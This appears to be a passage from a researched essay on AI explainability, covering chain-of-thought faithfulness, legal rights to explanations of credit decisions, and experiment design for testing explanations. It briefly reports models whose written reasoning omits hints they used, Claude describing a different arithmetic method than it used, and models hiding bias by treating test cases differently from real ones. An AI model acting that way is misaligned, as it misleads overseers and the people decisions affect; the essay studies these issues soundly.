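Other experiments measured agreement or trust, so they only resemble a test of the shift from "why" to "how". In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew something relevant that the AI didn't. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. If people had agreed more because they learned more about the process, extensive reasoning should probably have had a larger effect.

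Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral scenarios and showed it to 800 people. Participants who agreed with the outcome often trusted the reasoning despite its errors. A confident tone made participants scrutinise the reasoning less, but hardly changed how much they said they trusted it.

The hint tests have no human readers, and Levy and colleagues asked people to predict their scores but not to rate their understanding of the model. A direct test would have to give some people a bare list of what a language model had considered and give others nothing, which none of these experiments did.

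### What written reasoning can still reveal

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it omits a hint. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is C might lead a model to consider C first and then find a real argument for it. The chain of thought would leave out the professor's opinion but correctly describe some of the steps that followed.

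Written steps can also affect the answer. Levy and colleagues could only create their test because deleting some sentences changed later ones, and they point out that models are more accurate with written reasoning than without it. The argument is strongest for problems a model can't solve without writing down intermediate results, because the answer must then depend on the text in some way. Hint tests are close to the opposite case, since a model can copy the suggested answer without working anything out.

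However, some answers depend on the text more than others. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and the effect on the answers differed substantially between tasks. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model for bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation exactly. That seems right, but detecting bad behaviour isn't enough for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

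Gema and colleagues measured how much a chain of thought adds for a reader who already has the answer. The reader, a language model called GPT-5.6-Luna, rated how far each answer catered to the user's preference. With the chain of thought, its ratings scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only 0.01 to 0.02 of this came from the chain of thought when the user had stated the preference, and possibly none when the preference came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, an older and less accurate reader, gained 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition, so the chain of thought may be more useful to readers who can infer less from the answer.

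Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for identifying what a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including intermediate steps it never writes down. In a commentary on this work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache write that these reportable contents lie in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

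This kind of evidence covers only part of the process. If the bank's model had "postcode" ready to put into words when it refused the applicant, but mentioned only her debts, an investigator would have good reason to be suspicious but would still need to find out whether the postcode had changed the decision and by how much. The method may also miss processing that never takes a form the model could report. The two pathways Claude used to add 36 and 59 could be an example, since it described a different method when the researchers asked.

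## Is it enough to give people inputs and reasons?

Reasons are often enough to get people to accept a decision, but someone who wants to contest it may also need to know how much each reason counted. US and EU law mostly requires more than a list of inputs, but not the full decision rule.

### The case for giving reasons

When a bank agent refuses a loan, the applicant expects a reason, such as heavy debts, not an account of what happened in the agent's brain. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, recommend holding AI systems to a similar standard for now. They distinguish explanation from transparency. A bank can explain an algorithm's decision without tracing every calculation inside it, just as people can explain a decision without knowing which neurons fired.

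US law doesn't always require people to give reasons for their decisions. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one.

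A list of inputs can give people grounds to question a decision. An applicant who knows only that the bank refused her has little reason to suspect a mistake. If the list shows that the bank considered her religion or never looked at her credit report, she has good reason to ask for a fuller explanation.

A second argument concerns what the public will accept. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* that justifications can produce "perceived legitimacy" in public decision-making without the harms of full transparency. Perceived legitimacy means that people regard a decision as legitimate and worthy of acceptance. Full transparency would require officials to disclose their discussions of the system's goals, as well as the programmers' work and the source code.

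A sketch from the comedy show *Little Britain* illustrates the problem. An official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no." Turning her screen round to show him an inscrutable algorithm would only make the scene more absurd.

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht expect several harms from full transparency. Officials who deliberate in public may be afraid to change their minds or ask "stupid" questions. Code simple enough for the public to follow would probably be easier to game. Most people couldn't find the relevant parts in so much material, and some would suspect that the published code wasn't the real one. A short justification avoids many of these problems and still lets people know whom to hold responsible.

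However, this does not support giving people only a list of inputs. In their example of a good explanation, an AI system helps a bank clerk with a loan application. The customer learns how much collateral she needs for a loan of that size, what percentage of people with less collateral have defaulted, and that she is 100 short. This gives her a cut-off, a change that would alter the outcome, and the evidence behind the rule, none of which Demirdag's participants received.

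De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht admit that their analysis rests on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses". They also accept that auditors and researchers may need access to the process.

### What a reason has to show

According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input decided or influenced the outcome. They say it should answer at least one of these questions:

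- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

A list of inputs nearly answers the first question, since Doshi-Velez and colleagues would accept a list of factors, "ideally ordered by significance". But an unordered list doesn't show whether any item influenced the result, so it fails their general standard. To answer the other two questions, a bank has to reveal something about how it combines the inputs.

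It can do this without publishing its model. To find out whether race affected a refusal, someone can run the algorithm again with only the applicant's race changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also propose treating the explanation as a simple rule of its own and comparing its predictions with the model's:

e(x′) = f(x′) for every x′ close to x

Here x stands for the applicant's inputs, x′ for a slightly changed version of them, f for the AI system and e for the rule in the explanation. An explanation that passes this test is called locally faithful.

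The test result depends on how much the scores are changed. Rule B, the made-up lending rule, requires a debt score of at least 0.4 and a payment score of at least 0.5. An applicant with a debt score of 0.3 and a payment score of 0.6 reads that she needs a debt score of at least 0.4. If the test changes each score by at most 0.05, her debt score stays below 0.4, so the model refuses her every time, as the explanation would lead her to expect. The explanation passes, but the test doesn't show whether paying off debts would get her the loan.

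Now suppose the test changes each score by up to 0.15, with all changes equally likely. The explanation agrees with the model about 97% of the time. But when the explanation predicts a loan, the bank would still refuse one time in six, because the applicant's payment score has fallen below 0.5. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a system to be explainable a certain proportion of the time. A regulator who looked only at overall agreement could miss the cases that matter most to applicants.

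### Accepting a decision and checking it

People can accept an unfair decision or reject a fair one, so perceived legitimacy is not the same as legitimacy. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht say openly that they are aiming for perceived legitimacy. They expect, among other benefits, that people who receive justifications will be more willing to act as "good losers" and move on. That is desirable if the bank was right to refuse the loan, but an applicant whose records it misread would do better to contest the decision.

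They also consider the objection that officials will invent attractive reasons after the fact, which they call "window-dressing". In reply, they cite research by Naurin on EU lobbyists, who have to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. This is some evidence that people don't behave completely differently in private. But it doesn't show that the arguments people present are the ones that moved them, and a bank's letter could likewise give polite, sensible reasons that were not the real ones.

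An applicant can at least question a bank agent, which she can't do with a printed list of reasons. She can ask the agent whether a larger deposit would have helped, or why a neighbour with similar debts got a loan, and compare the answers.

Human answers are not a very high standard, though. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. The comparison with human officials may therefore show that we ask too little of them, not that giving reasons is enough.

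In one respect, an algorithm is easier to question than a person. Someone with access to it can change one fact and run it again, and the result won't depend on memory or embarrassment. To make this possible, the bank must have kept the inputs and the version of the model it used. The test may also need sensitive data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that nobody can identify which inputs stand in for age if the data never included age.

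The applicant usually can't run such tests herself. Reasons can substitute for an account of the process only if somebody can check them against the process, so de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's argument depends on the auditors they mention briefly.

### What it takes to contest a refusal

Suppose the applicant who scored 11 points under the made-up points formula, when she needed 30, finds that the missed payment on her record is someone else's. Correcting the mistake would add only 10 points, so the bank would still refuse her at 21. To know whether a correction would get her the loan, she needs the weights or an answer to a what-if question.

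If she objects to the rule rather than the data, she needs to know more. She can hardly argue that the bank gives too much weight to debt without some idea of how much it gives.

In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule challenged fewer bad decisions than people who saw only the available data, so the bank should not necessarily send everyone its formula. Those participants were judging made-up cases in a survey, and a lawyer preparing an appeal would probably make better use of the rule. Still, the experiment suggests that the weights help most when they answer a question the applicant is asking.

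### A right based on trust

The right to an explanation could also rest on what a company owes people who hand over their data. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from informed consent. A customer consents to a company's use of her data based on some explanation of what the company will do. With machine learning, the company can't complete that explanation in advance, because it often can't predict which data the system will use or what it will infer from them.

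The customer therefore takes a risk, and by asking for her consent, the company invites her to trust it. Kim and Routledge argue that she can reasonably trust it only if it is ready to answer for what happens later, including by explaining it. They derive two rights from this. People whom an algorithm has harmed or wronged have a right to a "remedial explanation". Other customers have a right to an "updating explanation", which tells them what has happened to their data since they consented, so they can decide whether to keep trusting the company. Both explanations should cover how the system works in general and how it treated the person who asks.

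One of their cases shows how little a true statement about inputs can reveal. Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card in 2019. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, said it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

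This may well have been true, but an algorithm can discriminate by gender without having gender as an input. So the statement didn't settle whether the algorithm had treated her worse because she was a woman. Kim and Routledge think she should have received an understandable explanation of why she got this result, including the specific features that led to it.

They accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis when a company doesn't need consent. Public decisions such as tax assessments don't depend on consent either, so a right to have them explained would need another basis, such as fairness or the ability to appeal.

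Kim and Routledge's claim that a readiness to explain is "unique" in giving people this assurance is also doubtful. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe two other ways to hold a system to account, namely statistics about its decisions and mathematical proof that it follows a given procedure. Statistics comparing the limits of similar men and women might have told Hansson more about discrimination than a list of features, though not why her own limit was so low.

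### Where the legal duties fall on the scale

On the scale of disclosure from categories of input to the full rule, the main legal duties fall roughly as follows:

| Duty | When it applies | What the person should receive | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | After a lender refuses credit | Specific reasons for the refusal | The most influential inputs, usually without numbers |
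| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | When an organisation collects or obtains personal data | Meaningful information about the logic involved | A general description of the rule |
| GDPR, Article 15 | When the person asks | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | Influence of inputs, or a change that would alter the outcome |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | After certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear, but probably at least the main inputs |

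Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender has to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A list of everything it considered shouldn't be enough, because some of those items may have counted in the applicant's favour. A reason such as "Your debts are too high for your income" identifies an input that counted against the applicant, but not how much it counted.

Lenders also have some choice over which reason to give. The commentary on Regulation B, the rule that accompanies the Act, suggested two comparisons for finding the main reason, and they can give different answers for the same applicant. Whichever comparison the lender uses, an applicant whose letter gives only the main reason doesn't learn from it how much she would have to improve.

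### Dun & Bradstreet and the "logic involved"

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require them to provide it without being asked, and Article 15 lets people ask for it.

Scholars disagreed for years about what the GDPR requires. As Kim and Routledge recount, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it mainly requires general information before a decision, while Selbst and Powles argued that it also gives people a right to an explanation afterwards. The clearest reference to "an explanation of the decision reached" is in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble.

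The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's leading ruling on the question, confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing.

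In principle, a statement about weights gives more information than a list of inputs, but equal weights for age and address mean little to someone who doesn't know how the company turns them into numbers. The statement also didn't explain why a woman with such a good score couldn't get a €10 contract.

An expert for the Vienna court that referred the case wanted the company to disclose much more:

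- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to be given a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. Together, this information would have amounted to the full rule and a set of test cases for it.

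The Court of Justice took a position between the company's and the expert's. It held that the woman was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because people need a concise and intelligible explanation. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculations are complicated. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, one that tells her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

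The word "actually" means the explanation has to be faithful. A merely plausible story about the score wouldn't meet the standard, even if it satisfied the woman. But the Court didn't adopt the expert's list, so she may not be able to check the explanation herself.

When a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out a national law that generally denied access when a trade secret was involved. In trade secret cases, a judge or regulator may be able to compare the explanation with the decision process even if the applicant can't.

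One paragraph of the English judgment could be misread as accepting an input explanation. It requires the company to describe the procedure and principles so that the person can understand "which of his or her personal data have been used". The Court of Justice's press release about the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better. The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. A list of data doesn't give them those reasons, so a company that sends only a list is taking a legal risk.

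The right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, which the Court has interpreted broadly. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. But if a bank agent treats the score as just one of many considerations, the applicant may not be able to demand the logic behind the score.

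### Article 86 and its uncertain start date

Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of this gap because it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It concerns decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

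A bank could describe the system's role by saying that the algorithm recommends and an agent decides, without explaining how either weighs debts. The "main elements" might include the reasons that counted most, or only the outcome and the data behind it. Judges could interpret "meaningful" as the Court of Justice did in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But Article 86 doesn't mention the logic involved, so companies could argue that it requires less.

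Regulators can ask for more than inputs and reasons. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. This power covers systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The official text on EUR-Lex excludes certain systems that financial institutions provide, so the power probably won't cover many bank algorithms.

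The Omnibus also made it less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* originally set a general start date of 2 August 2026, which covered Article 86. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Omnibus moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The new timetable covers the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Article 86 either, as it amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95.

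*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, Article 86 therefore already applies.

A bank could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives this objection some support because it describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". Unless a court rejects the objection, an applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 is safer relying on the GDPR, if the decision was automated enough for the GDPR right to apply.

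## How can explanations be designed so that people do not overestimate what they know?

The most sensible approach is to find out what a person wants to know, answer that question, and tell them what the answer leaves out. Researchers know a fair amount about what people ask, but much less about whether explanations like this stop people from overestimating their understanding.

### Start with the question

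A refused applicant may have any of four questions. The table shows the least a bank could disclose to answer each one, although the law may require more.

| Her question | The least that answers it | What she still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| What did you consider? | A complete list of inputs, with the values on file for her | How much each one counted |
| What counted against me? | The inputs that lowered her score most, and whom the bank compared her with | Whether changing them would be enough |
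| What can I change? | Two or three counterfactuals about things she controls, and what has to stay the same | Whether the rule is reasonable |
| Is the rule sound? | Independent test results, including error rates for people like her | Why she got this result |

People often want to know more than one of these things. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people with little technical knowledge to vote on whether to adopt an AI system. Half considered the algorithm for Austrian job-seekers, and half a wristband that detects falls by elderly people. They could question a researcher for 30 minutes before voting.

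Participants asked 31 questions about inputs, 28 of them about the job-seeker algorithm. They wanted to know which facts it used, how it weighted them, and why it used them. A list of inputs would have answered only the first question. People who thought a system was risky also asked why anyone wanted to introduce it, which requires a purpose explanation.

The participants were voting on a system, not appealing against a decision, so refused applicants might ask different questions. Only 6 of the participants' nearly 400 questions were about how the system would handle a particular case, but a refused applicant would probably start by asking about her own.

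In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 laypeople cards with twelve kinds of information about an AI system, such as its inputs, a bar chart of feature attributions and a decision rule. Participants chose the cards that would help them with tasks like selling a house or lowering their risk of diabetes. They used the input card to see what the AI had based its decision on and to check whether it had missed anything important. One called the inputs a "profile", and another said they were "stating the facts".

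This is a more modest view of inputs than Demirdag's participants seem to have taken. Perhaps seeing the inputs next to a rule and a decision tree helped people, since it makes it fairly obvious that a list of inputs doesn't fully explain how a decision was made.

Participants also used explanations to answer questions that the explanations did not address. One noticed that body weight had a higher importance score than exercise and decided to eat differently instead of going to the gym every day. The chart showed what had counted most in the prediction, but not which change would help most. Counterfactuals were more useful for choosing a change, and one participant said that a counterfactual was the only card that showed how to raise the price of a house.

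Some people didn't want to know how the AI worked when judging whether it was right. One participant said they couldn't judge a medical AI's reasoning without medical training, so knowing its accuracy would be enough. This seems reasonable, so the last row of the table lists test results instead of the bank's formula.

### Why preferences are a poor guide

A bank could ask customers which explanations they like. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) did roughly this in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, in two studies with 216 and 960 people. Respondents repeatedly chose between a counterfactual and a ranking of the most important inputs as explanations of an advert or a loan decision.

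Respondents preferred rankings to counterfactuals for approved loans but showed no significant preference for refused loans, so even the applicants who stand to gain most from a counterfactual didn't clearly favour it. Respondents also generally preferred explanations with six inputs to those with three, and for loans they preferred specific inputs to broad categories.

The respondents guessed what a fictional customer would like, and nobody tested what they had learned from either explanation. A bank that followed these results would list more inputs, which might make customers feel better informed without helping them predict anything.

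In a loan task described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants rated their understanding lower with counterfactuals than with explanations based on the inputs. A bank that chose explanations by these ratings could therefore drop counterfactuals, even though they best tell applicants what to do next.

### NIST's four principles

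Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, propose that an explainable system should meet four conditions:

- Explanation: it gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process.
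- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The third condition rules out plausible but false stories. It still allows explanations to leave out detail, because a full account may be useless to most readers. A short, true list of inputs could therefore arguably meet the first three conditions and still leave people thinking they understand the process.

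The fourth condition concerns the limits of the system, not of the explanation. For example, a program that identifies birds should report that it can't find one when given a photo of an apple. A similar condition for explanations would require them to state what they don't cover. Phillips and colleagues come close to this when they describe Gilpin and colleagues' proposal that simplifying an explanation must not hide a system's key limitations.

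### Saying what the explanation leaves out

The bank could add a sentence to its list of inputs: "This list doesn't show how much each item counted, or what would have changed our decision." The sentence would cost almost nothing to add and would reveal no secrets.

*Explanation Navigator* tested a similar idea with charts of AI predictions. In one version, a chatbot told people what a chart couldn't show. In another, it also directed them to information that answered their question. People who were only told the limits of a chart about a single prediction rated it as less detailed than people who saw it without a chatbot did. The researchers suggest that being told the limits had made people more aware of what was missing.

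The lower rating is the reaction one would hope for, though it doesn't prove that people drew fewer wrong conclusions. Companies might resist adding an honest note because it can make an explanation look worse. Participants found the chatbot more useful when it also helped them find the missing information, so a bank should probably tell applicants where to get it.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes adding a second explanation to prevent the wrong conclusions people are likely to draw from the first. The designer works out what the first explanation states and what it leaves unspecified, then fills the gaps that readers would probably fill incorrectly. For example, if a chart shows an attribution of 0 for a loan applicant's payment record, the bank could add that a better record would have got her the loan. However, the second explanation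 will also have gaps.

These ideas still need testing on explanations that only list inputs. People may skip a warning as easily as they skip terms and conditions, and one that appears on every letter would probably stop working.

### Asking people to explain or predict

Another remedy is to let people discover for themselves that they know less than they thought. Schmude and colleagues mention that this can be done by asking people to explain the system in their own words or by asking them exam questions about it.

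Exam questions look more promising for a bank because test results made Chromik and colleagues' participants more modest even without a moderator. A bank's website could ask the applicant who scored 11 points under the made-up points formula, "Would you have got the loan without the missed payment?" If she answers yes, she learns that she was wrong and also something about the rule, because the bank would still have refused her.

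A quiz may annoy someone who has just been refused a loan, though, and it could make her doubt things she does understand. Meyers and colleagues found that trying to explain one thing makes people less sure that they understand other things.

Feeling less knowledgeable doesn't always make people more cautious. After the question sessions in Austria, 4 participants rated their understanding higher than before and 6 rated it lower, but 9 became more confident in their vote. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Others felt something was missing but couldn't say what, so inviting questions isn't enough. A list of possible questions might help people notice what they haven't asked.

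### Letting people try other inputs

A what-if tool lets an applicant change her details and see what the bank would have decided. She can check her assumptions without having to understand a formula.

The evidence for interactive explanations is mixed. Schmude and colleagues report that these explanations improved understanding in an experiment on university admissions by Cheng and colleagues, but worsened it in a later one on car insurance by Bove and colleagues. Bove and colleagues suspect that the topic made the difference. Chromik and colleagues' participants could also make up borrowers and see what the AI predicted for them, yet they did only slightly better than guessing. People may try too few cases, or only the ones they expect to work.

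A simpler option is a counterfactual that gives a range, such as "We would have approved the loan at any debt ratio from 0% to 26%." The applicant then knows that lowering her debt ratio below 26% won't hurt her. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, such ranges improved both people's understanding of the model and their reliance on it, which neither feature importance scores nor single-value counterfactuals significantly did.

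As with counterfactuals, enough answers from a what-if tool could reveal the bank's rule. The applicant faces a risk too. Phillips and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can hide a bias by treating artificial test cases differently from real ones. Someone independent should therefore check that the tool runs the same model that makes the real decisions.

### Showing the whole rule

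A bank that uses a simple points formula could show an applicant the formula with her own numbers in it:

50 (start) + 6 (job) + 10 (assets) − 45 (debt) − 10 (missed payment) = 11, and you needed 30.

This puts a local explanation inside a global one. Several of Jin and colleagues' participants wanted something similar. When they saw a rule or a decision tree, they looked for the branch that applied to their own house, and the researchers recommend highlighting it. But even a tree with two inputs confused several people. Some also thought a rule was an instruction that humans had given the AI, when it was meant to describe what the AI had learned.

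If the bank's real model is too complicated to show, the bank could replace it with one simple enough to show. Phillips and colleagues call such models "self-interpretable", because the model is its own explanation. Some researchers think these models are less accurate than complicated ones. Rudin disagrees, and argues that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions without proof that no interpretable model is as accurate.

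A simple model removes any doubt about whether the explanation is faithful, but people can still misread it. Phillips and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people sometimes predicted a model's output better when they saw less of the model, perhaps because too much information overwhelmed them. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, explanations in the form of rules or examples often made people rely on an AI more, even when it was wrong, without significantly improving their performance.

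### How to test an explanation

To find out whether an explanation makes people overestimate what they know, a bank can compare how much it raises their ratings of their own understanding with how much it raises their test scores. The made-up points formula would work for this experiment.

1. Tell everyone about the same refused application, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group gets no explanation. The second gets the complete list of inputs. The third gets the list and the points for each input, but not the starting score or the cut-off. The fourth gets the full rule.
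2. Before any test, ask everyone to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand how the bank combined its information. The question has to make sense to people who got no explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), that group skipped the questions about the AI agent and its explanations, so those ratings had no baseline.
3. Describe twelve new applicants and ask whether the bank would lend to each. Let people keep their explanation in front of them, so that the test doesn't measure memory.
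4. Ask separately whether each applicant would probably repay. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* similarly asked for two estimates, the true price of a house and the AI's prediction, which helps to separate knowledge of the AI from general knowledge.
5. Add four questions that a list of inputs does answer, such as whether the applicant's postcode mattered.
6. Ask how confident people are in each answer, as *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) did, and don't tell them the correct answers until the end.
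7. Subtract the first group's average rating and score from those of the other groups.

The experiment needs enough people to detect a small improvement. If scores out of twelve have a standard deviation of 1.8, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a question, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.8 / 0.5)² ≈ 203 people.

Here are some invented results for groups of about 200:

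| Group | Rating (1–7) | Predictions correct (out of 12) | Questions about inputs correct (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Inputs | 4.4 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Inputs and weights | 4.7 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Full rule | 5.1 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

In this example, the list of inputs raises the rating by 1.3 points but the prediction score by only 0.1. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence intervals are about 1.0 to 1.6 for the rating and −0.25 to 0.45 for the score. The list clearly makes people feel they understand the process better, but any improvement in their prediction score is probably less than half a question.

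We can compare each explanation's effects with those of the full rule, which raises the rating of felt understanding by 2.0 points and the prediction score by 4.0. The list produces 65% (1.3 / 2.0) of the full rule's effect on felt understanding but only 2.5% (0.1 / 4.0) of its effect on prediction. Adding the weights raises these figures to 80% and 45%, so people still overestimate what they have learned, but by less.

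If the two percentages for the list had been similar, the higher rating would have looked like a reasonable update. The comparison wouldn't work if the full rule didn't raise ratings, which could happen if people found it overwhelming. The researchers would then have to report the two changes separately.

The last column shows that people learned from the list which facts the bank used, so they would have had good reason to feel better informed about that. But the rating question was about how the bank combined the facts, and the prediction scores suggest that they had learned almost nothing about this.

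Researchers can test a remedy in the same experiment by adding a fifth group that reads the list with a note about what it leaves out. If this group's rating fell from 4.4 to about 3.2 while its scores stayed the same, the note would have worked. If the note also made people do worse on the questions about inputs, it would have taught them to ignore information that is in the list.
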